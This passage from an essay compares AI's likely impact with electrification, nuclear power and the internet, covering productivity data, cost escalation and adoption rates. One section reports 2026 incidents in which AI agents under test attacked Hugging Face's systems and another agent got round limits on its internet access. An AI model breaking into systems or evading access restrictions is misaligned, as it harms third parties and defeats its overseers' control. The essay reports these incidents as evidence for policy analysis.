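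The argument about aggressive users also needs a distinction between kinds of effect. National productivity is an average. If firms that produce 5% of output double their productivity and nothing else changes, the national figure rises by about 5%, unless those firms also take business from the others. But an AI company could build far more capable systems, or an army could deploy dangerous ones, while most offices carried on as before. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the speed of progress in methods is not directly relevant to AI's impact because benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment. That is a reasonable claim about productivity, and a much less secure one about risks that need only a single user. (They leave military AI out of their analysis.)

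### Evidence from software

Conditions in software development favour a short delay between adopting AI and becoming more productive. Programmers adopted AI early, their work is already digital, and a new version of a program can reach users without anyone rebuilding a factory. A study by He and colleagues found that coding output doubled at one firm, which suggests that AI makes a substantial difference to work, at least in firms that use it heavily. But code is an intermediate product, so doubling it does not necessarily double the output of finished goods and services.

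In research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's summary, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

A simple calculation shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose that each release needs a fixed amount of coding and a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build and testing it, and that AI speeds up only the coding. Let c be coding's original share of the time. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, the time for a release falls to

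c/2.8 + (1 − c)

of what it was. A 30% rise in releases means that this equals 1/1.3, or 0.77, which gives c ≈ 0.36. Even if coding then took no time at all, releases could rise by only 1/0.64 − 1, or about 56%, until somebody sped up the other work. The figure of 180% is an upper one, and programmers may also be writing code that nobody needs, so 0.36 is not an estimate of how programmers spend their time.

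These findings support Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the mechanism, since most of the increase in coding did not reach users as new products, even in an industry with few physical barriers. They give less support to a long delay. Output per hour in American manufacturing rose by 28% from 1899 to 1919, while software releases rose by 30% within a few years of the first widely used AI coding tools. Releases are a cruder measure than output per hour, since a small update may count as much as a major product, and downloads stayed flat, which suggests that many of the additional releases were worth little. Still, nothing in the software results suggests that reorganising the remaining work will take decades, and AI systems can already do some of the testing.

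National productivity statistics are too coarse to settle the question at this stage. Even the top of the essay's range for 2024, spread over two years, is only about 0.4 percentage points a year. In Crafts's figures, American labour productivity growth rose by 0.9 points between the early and the late 1990s, and economists spent years arguing about how much of that to credit to computers. Productivity growth in a given year may be high because of a business recovery or layoffs of the least productive workers, or low because of the hidden investment in the J-curve. Comparisons between firms or industries that use AI to different degrees are more informative, for the same reason that David and Wright learned more from comparing industries than from the national total.

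### Which part of the delay applies to AI

The 40-year figure is not a general rule. Delays have ranged from a few decades to about a century, their length depends on an arbitrary choice of starting date, and they had different causes. Several of the things that slowed electrification are also weaker for AI. A factory owner who had paid for a steam engine and a building designed around it had good reason to wait until they wore out before switching to electricity. A firm that subscribes to an AI service can often change its software within months, and the network that delivers the service already exists.

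When the gain from a technology depends on other changes, it will not arrive before those changes do. This held for factories in the United States and, less dramatically, in Britain, and software development now shows a similar pattern. Hesse's test for analogies is whether two things share the features that produced the outcome, so it gives different results for different kinds of work. A translator who receives and returns texts by email can pass on the gain almost at once, while a hospital may first have to change its staffing, records and legal responsibilities.

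A forecaster can estimate the delay for a particular industry by listing the changes it needs and working out how long each would take, which ones must wait for others, and which ones AI could speed up. The delay might be two years for customer service and twenty for surgery. It also helps to measure how firms use AI. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on unit drive while it was spreading, so historians have had to infer its progress from engineers' debates and textbooks. Surveys that record only whether firms use AI will leave a similar gap, because they don't distinguish a company that has reorganised its work around AI from one whose staff use a chatbot to edit emails.

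## Nuclear power: a proven technology that stalled

Electric motors took decades to change American factories, but they eventually reached nearly all of them. Nuclear power has not spread as far. By the 1950s engineers had shown that reactors could supply the public with electricity, and many governments expected reactors to supply a large part of it by the end of the century. Reactors now supply about 9% of the world's electricity.

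A nuclear reactor splits heavy atoms, usually uranium, and uses the heat from this fission to make steam for a turbine. Each fission also releases neutrons, uncharged particles that can split more atoms and keep the reaction going.

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated nuclear power. In 1933 a leading authority on the atom dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms. Forty years later the American government forecast about twelve times as much nuclear capacity by 2000 as the country actually built. In debates about AI, people cite the first error against sceptics and the second against enthusiasts.

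### What Rutherford said and what Szilard thought of

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, warned a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting power from splitting atoms were "the merest moonshine", according to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature*. In the usual story, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times* the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction while walking in London, as a traffic light changed.

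The surviving versions of the speech differ on how much Rutherford ruled out. In the *Times* report, which Today in Science History reproduces, he called the energy from breaking down atoms "a very poor kind of thing". Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote a version that limits his claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and the knowledge of the day. But his biographer A. S. Eve (1939) has him add that people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), a cable report that reached New Zealand two days after the speech, has him say simply that experiments had proved such hopes to be moonshine.

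If Rutherford meant only the methods of 1933, he was right. At the same meeting, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton described a machine that fired protons at lithium with energies of up to 700,000 electronvolts. Splitting a lithium nucleus releases about 17 million electronvolts, roughly 25 times the proton's energy, so the machine needed one proton in 25 to split a nucleus to break even. Only one in many millions did. If Rutherford said "ever", he went beyond his evidence, which concerned only one way of splitting atoms. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before, and the *Nature* report already called it a very powerful weapon of research.

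The date of Szilard's idea is also uncertain. The historian Lisa Jardine points out in *A Point of View* that Szilard told the story in two ways. In one he had the idea while reading the newspaper, and in the other he puzzled over the problem for weeks and solved it in early October. Jardine thinks the later date is more plausible but admits that this is a guess.

If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could cause two more, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ reactions, enough to use up half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard did not know of any such element. His 1934 patent application proposed carbon and beryllium, together with a particle made of two neutrons that nobody had observed. The scheme would not have worked, and he thought beryllium might work partly because the published mass of helium was wrong.

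In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann supplied the missing fact when they found evidence in Berlin that neutrons split uranium. Szilard had already worked out how to use such an element. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* notes that his concept worked the first time anyone tried it, on 2 December 1942. The first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956. The breakthrough therefore came a day, a few weeks, five years, nine years or 23 years after Rutherford's dismissal, depending on what we count as one.

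### What one mistaken expert can show

The computer scientist Stuart Russell used the shortest of these intervals in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), his contribution to an online debate that began with Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had suggested that machines of the kind people feared were centuries away. Russell replied that a new insight may overturn an authoritative denial within hours, but added that this did not prove AI would be a catastrophe.

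Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, lists more such cases in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he supervised the first one.

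But Fermi did think a chain reaction was possible. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he called it a "remote possibility", and when his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, he said 10%. Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if it means they may die of it. About one in ten events given a 10% chance should happen, so Fermi's estimate may have been reasonable, but acting as if 10% were zero would have been a serious mistake.

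These stories refute the claim that a technology must be far off if a great expert dismisses it. To decide how much weight a dismissal deserves, we need to know how often experts dismiss technologies that soon arrive and how often they dismiss those that don't. Suppose they dismiss 60% of the first group and 90% of the second, and that we gave some technology a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, before asking them. A dismissal multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.9, which makes them 1 to 6, or a 14% chance. The dismissal is then weak evidence, as Russell's argument requires. But if experts dismissed only 10% of the technologies that soon arrived, a dismissal would lower the chance to under 3%.

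Rutherford's case shows only that the first of these figures is above zero. We can't estimate it from a list of famous mistakes, because such a list leaves out the experts who correctly said that something would not work, and few people remember them. Experts in the same field have also been too optimistic. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control nuclear fusion within two decades. Seventy years later, no fusion plant sells electricity.

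Frederick Soddy, who was also eminent, disagreed with Rutherford about atomic energy, as an article in UnHerd points out. When experts disagree, their reasons are more informative than their fame. An expert who says that a perpetual-motion machine is impossible relies on a law that covers every design, whereas Rutherford had shown at most that the known methods failed. Similarly, someone who identifies a flaw in today's language models may be right about those models and still be wrong about AI in general.

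The story doesn't help us date AI's arrival either. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from the same website as the Fermi story, concedes that even the first person to see that a technology is possible cannot predict exactly when it will arrive.

### Twelve times too much capacity

Once reactors worked, US officials became very optimistic about nuclear power. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, hoped that his listeners' children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". The Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and its forecasts of nuclear capacity rose steeply in the 1960s.

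| Forecast made in | For the year | Forecast, gigawatts | Actual, gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 1980 | 40 | 52 |
| 1967 | 1980 | 120–170 | 52 |
| 1972 | 1980 | 132 | 52 |
| 1972 | 2000 | about 1,200 | 98 |

The 1962 forecast was the most accurate, although the Commission had the least experience then. Over the next few years, General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. Other utilities took the low prices as a sign that reactors had become cheap and ordered many more. In *Light Water* (1978), Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian argued that the industry had mistaken the prices manufacturers promised for costs that someone had achieved. The 1967 forecasters had more data than those of 1962, but much of it was orders for plants not yet completed.

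Slower growth in demand explains part of the error. American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, which would have multiplied it by 6.2 between 1973 and 2000. Instead it grew by about 2.7% a year and only doubled. A forecast that assumed the old growth rate would have been about three times too high in gigawatts, even if it had predicted nuclear power's share perfectly. The rest of the error, roughly a factor of four, arose because utilities chose reactors far less often than the Commission expected. They ordered about 250 and cancelled roughly half.

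### Costs that rose with experience

Apart from slower demand, utilities stopped choosing reactors mainly because of their cost. Farmer and Lafond note that electricity from American nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive while solar modules became far cheaper. For much of that time, experts' forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three. Wright's law would have wrongly predicted that nuclear costs would fall as more plants were built.

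Arnulf Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, examined France, where conditions looked much better. A single state-owned utility, EDF, built 58 reactors to a few standard designs. Regulation was stable and construction was fairly quick. Yet Grubler estimated from little-known public records that the last reactors cost roughly three times as much per unit of capacity as the first, after adjusting for inflation. He called this negative learning by doing.

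France's national audit office later published EDF's own figures, which show a smaller rise. In 2010 prices, the cost per kilowatt rose from about €1,070 at Fessenheim, the first of these stations, to about €2,060 at Chooz, one of the last. The number of reactors doubled nearly six times over the programme, so the cost per kilowatt rose by about 12% with each doubling. At the 20% learning rate found in aircraft production, it would have fallen to about €290.

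Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque (2015) used the audit figures in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*. They found that costs fell when EDF repeated the same type of reactor, but that its moves to larger types raised costs by more than the repetition saved.

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) has the largest sample, with 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all those ever built. Costs rose sharply in the United States but much less in most of the other countries, and they stayed fairly level in Japan after 1980. In South Korea they fell by about half between the first reactor, in the early 1970s, and those begun in the 2000s. Much of that fall came early, while Korea was still importing its reactors. After it adopted a standard design of its own, costs fell by about 1% a year.

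Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Grubler criticised the study in the same journal the following year. They objected to its use of overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built in a single night, with no interest to pay. Suppose two plants each need $5 billion of work, and their owners borrow at 8%. One owner spends $1 billion a year for five years and owes $5.9 billion at the end. The other spends half a billion a year for ten years and owes $7.2 billion. Both plants have an overnight cost of $5 billion, so the measure leaves out the extra interest caused by the delay.

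The critics also objected that early demonstration plants and reactors sold at a loss distorted the starting point, and that the Korean figures came from the industry without an independent audit. Lovering and her colleagues replied that overnight cost allows fair comparisons between countries and periods with different interest rates. That is a good reason to use it when studying how well people build, but a buyer also pays interest. The doubt about the Korean figures is more serious, because investigators there found in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts. Some of the apparent savings may therefore reflect poor checking. Still, the Korean accounts would have to contain a large error for the country's real cost trend to match the American one.

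### Why builders did not get cheaper

*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the cost of building American nuclear plants. Later plants of a standard design cost more than the first, contrary to industry expectations. Over half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from expenses outside the reactor hardware, such as engineering and the supervision of workers. The cost of containment buildings, the thick shells that hold in radiation, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of the increase. Workers on recent projects completed as little as a thirteenth of the work that industry guidelines assumed.

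These findings suggest how the industry could gain experience without making plants cheaper. A solar panel factory repeats the same steps millions of times, while a reactor builder assembles a huge structure outdoors, with a new workforce and on different ground each time. In the United States, dozens of utilities bought from four main reactor makers and hired different firms to design the rest of the plant, so lessons from one project often did not apply to the next. Manufacturers also moved to much larger reactors before anyone had run the smaller ones for long.

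Regulation added to the cost, especially when the rules changed during construction. Moving a pipe on a drawing is cheap, but once the pipe is in a concrete wall, workers have to break the wall open while the owner pays interest on everything already built. Long projects are more exposed to such changes, and they also slow down learning. An industry that builds a plant in two years can finish ten generations in twenty years, applying the lessons of each to the next, but one that takes ten years can finish only two.

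South Korea avoided several of these problems. One utility bought the reactors, and the same companies kept building similar units in pairs on existing sites. But France had many of the same advantages and its costs did not fall, so a standard design and a single buyer are not enough. The evidence, which comes mostly from two countries, supports a narrower rule, that costs can fall when the same team keeps building the same design under stable conditions.

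Farmer and Lafond's original collection showed that nuclear power is not unique in this respect. The known conditions for rising costs (large projects, frequent redesign and construction on site) also help us judge which new technologies are at risk.

### What Three Mile Island changed

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and about half of one reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped licensing new plants for about a year and ordered extensive changes to existing ones. It did not approve construction of another new plant until 2012.

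American reactor orders collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Utilities had ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, and costs had been climbing since the late 1960s. The accident probably made a recovery less likely and unfinished plants more expensive.

Lovering and colleagues' data include 51 American reactors that were under construction when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Their overnight costs ranged from about $1,800 to $11,000 per kilowatt. The response to the accident affected all of them, so it can't by itself explain a sixfold difference. How far along each project was and how well its managers ran it must also have mattered.

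The accident was slow to affect electricity supply. Nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from about 11% in 1979 to 19% in 1990, because utilities kept finishing plants they had ordered years before. This growth in output made the industry appear to be thriving in the 1980s.

Other countries responded to accidents in very different ways. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and their last reactors soon closed. Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and shut its last reactors in 2023, although they still worked. Japan, where that accident happened, stopped all its reactors but has since restarted some. France and South Korea kept building after both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Whether an accident leads to lasting restrictions depends on local politics and on what other power sources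 a country can use.

### Which nuclear lessons carry over to AI?

Writers on AI policy draw more on the history of nuclear weapons and their control than on that of nuclear power stations. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply lessons from nuclear history to AI. These works cover the early years of a dangerous technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

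Critics of the analogy between nuclear technology and AI say the two are too different, because AI is mostly software, is developed mainly by private firms, and has uses throughout the economy. Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful without close similarity. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence, and makes it possible to discuss radical proposals. It also provides warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A proposal that locks in one country's lead in AI may be rejected for the same reason.

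This is a good defence of using nuclear history to think about policy, but a forecast would still have to pass Hesse's test of shared causes. The review also covers only works that engage closely with nuclear history and make recommendations for AI, so it shows how researchers use the analogy, not how often such analogies predict correctly. Hatz repeats Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that nuclear history is a sample of one.

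Nuclear power shows that a technology can work and still not spread, just as Rutherford's case shows that an expert can be wrong, but we can't infer from single cases how often either happens. The reasons nuclear power stalled apply only weakly to AI software. Once developers have trained a model, they can copy it for almost nothing, while a reactor builder must repeat the construction for every reactor. AI developers also release new models every few months, so they learn from their mistakes sooner than reactor builders do. Customers can try an AI service for a month, whereas a utility had to commit billions of dollars for decades.

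Large data centres resemble power stations more closely. They need land, permits and grid connections, and local opposition can delay them. But much of their cost is for chips and other equipment that factories make in large numbers, and a data centre typically takes a few years at most to build. Delays could slow the growth of computing power without causing the increase in cost from one project to the next that occurred with reactors. AI developers would face some of the same costs as reactor builders if regulators required every new model to pass years of trials and changed the tests midway.

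Nuclear weapons are better evidence than nuclear power for a second inference, that states can restrain a powerful technology. Commercial nuclear power is poor evidence because the American, French and Korean governments all promoted it, though Germany closed working reactors. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. According to Boudreaux, whose work Hatz reviews, the treaty against their spread became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from stopping other countries from acquiring them.

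Control of nuclear weapons also relies on uranium and plutonium being hard to produce. Several works that Hatz reviews propose controlling advanced chips in a similar way, because few companies make them. Sastry and colleagues favour such controls but acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Chips are not radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect, and nothing in the nuclear case corresponds to the release of a trained model. Hatz cites Ord's (2022) account of how Soviet spies penetrated the wartime bomb project. Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union had to build reactors and did not test a bomb until 1949. A group that stole a trained model would need only enough computers to run it. Chip controls may therefore be much better at restraining the training of the largest models than the use of existing ones.

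### The AI incidents of 2026

Some people expect an accident to bring AI under control as well. According to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell said a Chernobyl-scale disaster might prompt governments to regulate AI. The incidents of 2026 were much smaller, but they are an early test of how companies and governments respond.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The testing organisation METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September another agent got round the limits on its internet access, and the company announced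 a wider pause (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It also reportedly shelved a model planned for October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

Official action was milder. New York city councillors held a hearing on AI risks (KSAT, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

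After Three Mile Island, the regulator could halt the industry by withholding the licences that every plant needed. No American agency has that power over AI models, so the companies decided when to stop and will decide when to start again. Demand also differs, since orders for reactors had all but stopped before the accident, whereas investors were still competing to fund AI. At the end of September, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (Reuters, 2026).

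So far, these incidents have produced pauses but no lasting restrictions. By early October, less than three months had passed since the attack on Hugging Face, while the commission that President Carter appointed after Three Mile Island took seven months to report, and new laws usually take longer. But if governments did restrict the training of new models, we might notice the effects much sooner than we did with reactors, because AI companies don't have a decade's worth of half-built models to finish.

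## The internet: fast adoption, wrong extrapolations and a crash

Unlike nuclear power, which stalled after engineers had shown that it worked, the internet kept spreading, but many early investors still lost their money. Between March 2000 and October 2002, the Nasdaq index of mostly American technology shares fell by 78%, and several companies that had laid the internet's cables went bankrupt. Investors had heard that traffic was growing extremely fast, that a network's value grows with the square of its users, and that each technology spreads faster than the last. Each claim was partly true, and people now make similar claims about AI.

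### Traffic that doubled every 100 days

The best-known figure of the boom appeared in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* (1998), which said internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The Associated Press attributed the figure to the government, but the government had not measured it. According to the blog post *Words Matter* (2003), the report's footnote cites a phone interview with someone at the market research firm J.D. Power. Elsewhere the department credits the estimate to UUNET, one of the largest carriers of long-distance internet traffic. *off-topic* (Odlyzko, 2010), a message to a mailing list of network operators, explains that UUNET's executives were mostly talking about the capacity of their own network, not the traffic on the whole internet.

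A quantity that doubles every 100 days doubles 3.65 times a year, so it grows by a factor of about 12.6 (2^3.65). After one year it is more than six times as large as a quantity that started at the same size and doubles annually.

| Years | Growth if doubling every 100 days | Growth if doubling every year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6-fold | 2-fold | 6.3 |
| 2 | 158-fold | 4-fold | 39 |
| 3 | 1,980-fold | 8-fold | 247 |
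| 4 | 24,800-fold | 16-fold | 1,550 |

Annual doubling was close to the truth. Coffman and Odlyzko, both at AT&T's research laboratories, estimated in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998) that traffic was growing by about 100% a year. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) put traffic on America's main long-distance links at 16 terabytes in December 1994, about 1,500 in December 1996, and between 20,000 and 35,000 in December 2000. The first two figures imply a doubling every 112 days, so the famous claim of doubling every 100 days had been nearly right for the two years when web browsers brought the public online. If traffic had kept doubling every 100 days after December 1996, it would have reached about 37 million terabytes in December 2000, over a thousand times the estimate.

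Few people checked the claimed growth rate, partly because good data were scarce. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, dates the last real traffic data to 1995, when the publicly funded American backbone closed. But simple arithmetic would have shown that the rate was implausible. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* calculates that if traffic had doubled every three months since 1994, each of 500 million users would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night, by the end of 2000. Most had modems limited to 28,000 bits a second and used them for less than an hour a day. Total traffic would have been about 240 exabytes a month (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), more than five times the 42.4 exabytes a month that Cisco's *the history and future of internet traffic* gives for the whole world in 2014.

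### Cables for traffic that did not come

Telecoms companies built their networks for the traffic growth they had heard about. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the American carrier Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and that the supply of optical fibre therefore could not meet demand for the next few years. *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2002) estimates that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, companies laid enough cable to multiply the miles of fibre in America's long-distance network by five, while new equipment let each fibre carry a hundred times as much. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

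The fourfold figure is easy to reconstruct from numbers that Coffman and Odlyzko had published in 1998. The internet then used only 10% of long-distance bandwidth. Private data lines used 45% and were growing by 40% a year, while phone calls used the other 45% and were growing by 10%. If these rates lasted four years, total demand would grow by a factor of

0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.6 + 1.7 + 0.7 = 4.0

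Investors believed a growth rate for the internet that was far too high, and they wrongly applied it to the entire network, most of which carried other traffic. Odlyzko later estimated, in a statement that *Words Matter* quotes, that companies had spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in the United States and $50 billion in other countries.

Many people in the industry also thought that new capacity would fill up immediately. In May 1998 the British academic network JANET doubled the capacity of its link to North America, and its press release described brisk use of the new line. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the network's daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third.

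### The careful forecast failed too

After correcting one extrapolation, Coffman and Odlyzko proposed another, a "Moore's law" for data traffic under which traffic doubles about once a year. They expected this growth to continue for the rest of the decade.

They had reasons to expect their rule to hold. American traffic had doubled annually in the early 1990s and again since 1997. Traffic on the Swiss academic network's link from the United States had grown by 88% a year for almost five years, and tripling the link's capacity had sped up growth only briefly. Plenty of material also remained to be sent, such as broadcast television and the contents of the world's hard disks. They warned that their rule was not a law of nature, and that it was more fragile than Moore's law because users could change their habits quickly. But people who predicted that such rules in computing would fail had usually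 been wrong, so they thought it safest to assume that this one would hold.

The prediction held until about 2002. Growth then slowed, and Odlyzko (2017), in *The Growth Rate and the Nature of Internet Traffic*, says that events falsified the prediction. By 2015 traffic in industrialised countries was growing by 20 to 30% a year. Odlyzko isn't sure why growth slowed. Nearly half the world's people were already online, so the number of users could not keep growing fast, and many users were moving to phones with small screens and data limits. Television programmes and hard disks did hold data that had not yet been sent over the internet, but people moved it there more slowly than the technology allowed.

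The change in growth rate made a large difference to how long the fibre would stay unused. If capacity matched demand in 1997, it was about 125 times too large four years later. Demand would catch up in seven years if it doubled every year, but would need almost 22 if it grew by 25% a year. The yearly doubling rule had a better record than the 100-day claim and had been checked on many networks. But it came without an explanation of what kept growth near 100% a year, so it gave no way to tell what would end that growth.

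### Is a network worth the square of its users?

Robert Metcalfe, who helped invent the Ethernet standard for connecting computers, gave investors a reason to value growth in users very highly. He argued around 1980 that a network's cost rises in proportion to its users while its value rises with their square. Each of n users can connect to n − 1 others, which makes n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. For large n this is close to half of n², so Metcalfe's law is

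V = kn²

where V is the network's value and k is a constant. Ten users can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190. If the law holds, any network that grows large enough will be worth more than it costs, and a company that loses money on every customer may still be a bargain.

In *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong* (2006), Bob Briscoe, Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly objected that it treats all pairs as equally valuable. Most people care a lot about a few contacts and hardly at all about the rest. Suppose that a user's best contact is worth 1, the second best ½, the third best ⅓ and so on. The network's value to that user is then

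1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/(n − 1) ≈ ln n

and its value to all n users is about n ln n. When a network grows from 100,000 users to 200,000, its value quadruples under Metcalfe's law but rises only 2.1-fold under this one.

They also pointed to how networks behave when deciding whether to connect to each other. Suppose one network has ten million users and another has one million. Under Metcalfe's law, connecting them gives each of the ten million users a million new contacts, and each of the million users ten million new contacts. The two groups gain equally, so the larger network should be willing to connect on equal terms. In practice, large internet carriers often demanded payment from small ones. Under the n ln n rule, the larger network's users gain 10 × ln(11/10), or 0.95 million units, and the smaller network's gain ln 11, or 2.4 million, so it makes sense for the smaller network to pay. This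 is some evidence for the n ln n rule, but a large carrier might also refuse a free connection because it hopes to take the small carrier's customers.

Later tests on company data supported Metcalfe's formula. He fitted it to Facebook's revenue himself in 2013. *Tencent and Facebook Data Validate Metcalfe's Law* (Zhang, Liu and Xu, 2015) compared several formulas using the revenue and user numbers of Facebook and the Chinese company Tencent, and found that the square fitted best. It also found that the companies' costs had risen with the square of their users, which contradicts the other half of Metcalfe's argument.

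Revenue is a doubtful measure of value, though, since most users of these services pay nothing. Both companies also got better at selling advertisements while they were gaining users, and the formula treats all of that improvement as an effect of the network's size. According to the company's annual reports, Facebook's monthly users multiplied by 2.5 between 2013 and 2023. Squaring that gives a predicted 6-fold rise in revenue, approximately, but revenue grew 17-fold. Some of the difference came from Instagram, which the company also owns. The rest is hard to attribute to new Facebook users, so the good fit of the early years may have been a coincidence of two rising trends.

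The law is also a poor fit for most AI services. A phone is useless if nobody else has one, but a person can use a chatbot to translate a letter whether it has a thousand users or a billion.

### The sceptics were wrong as well

The economist Paul Krugman noticed the weakness in Metcalfe's law years before Briscoe and his colleagues. He wrote in the magazine *Red Herring* in 1998 that the internet's growth would slow drastically because most people have nothing to say to each other. He predicted that by 2005 or so, it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's".

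Krugman's premise was sensible, but his conclusion did not follow from it. A network whose value grows as n ln n is still worth more per user as it expands. People also used the internet to search, shop and work, not only to talk to each other. Metcalfe had good reason to be optimistic, but he too underestimated the internet. In a 1995 column he predicted that it would collapse in 1996, and in 1997 he put a copy of the column in a blender and ate it in front of an audience.

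Krugman's forecast for 2005 is harder to score than its reputation suggests, because the result depends on what is measured. Online shops took only 2 to 3% of American retail sales that year, and the share was still below 10% two decades after Amazon went public, according to City Journal. In 2005 the forecast might have seemed nearly right to someone who looked at online shopping, but absurd to someone who counted users. The Commerce Department report that got traffic so wrong also cited expert forecasts of a billion people online by 2005, which was about right.

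### Does each technology spread faster than the last?

According to the same report, radio took 38 years to reach 50 million people, television 13 and the personal computer 16, while the internet took four. People still repeat this comparison about new products.

Even in these figures the computer was slower than television. The U.S. Department of Commerce also used different starting points, counting radio from when it first existed but the internet from when it opened to the general public. Counting the internet from 1969, when the first computers joined its predecessor, the Arpanet, would add more than twenty years to its adoption time. And because the population grew, 50 million people were about 40% of Americans in 1930 but under 20% in the late 1990s.

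Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn made a much better comparison in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. Countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, with shorter delays for newer technologies. Comin and Martí Mestieri extended the work to 25 technologies in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018). The average delay fell from over a century for steamships and motor ships to about seven years for the internet, whose invention they date to 1983.

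Comin and Mestieri separated how late a technology arrives in a country from how much people use it after it arrives. They could do this because diffusion curves bend. A country that starts 20 years late follows the same curve shifted 20 years to the right, while a country that uses half as much follows a lower curve. They found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they got new technologies, but falling further behind in how much they used them. In their model, these two changes together account for 80% of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820.

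The shrinking delay is a well-supported trend, but the data cover only technologies that did spread. An invention of the 1980s that will take a century to reach most countries can't yet appear in them as a slow case, so recent technologies seem to spread faster than they do. Products that run on the internet also did not necessarily spread as quickly as the internet itself. Odlyzko argued that new online products and services, apart from the web and its browsers, still took about a decade to become common.

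### How many people use generative AI, and how much

Generative AI has reached individuals faster than the computer or the internet did. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 and reported in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* that 55% used generative AI in August 2025, nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT. By comparison, 20% of adults used a computer three years after the release of the first IBM personal computer, and 30% used the internet three years after it opened to commercial traffic.

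A computer cost thousands of dollars in 1984, and a family had to buy one to use it at home. ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned. The comparison is therefore evidence that the next free online service will spread quickly, but much weaker evidence about how fast an AI product that needs new machines will spread.

These are the American figures for different kinds of use:

| Measure | Date | Share |
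|---|---|---|
| People aged 18–64 who use generative AI | August 2025 | 55% |
| Workers who use it for their job | August 2025 | 37% |
| Working hours spent using it | August 2025 | 5.7% |
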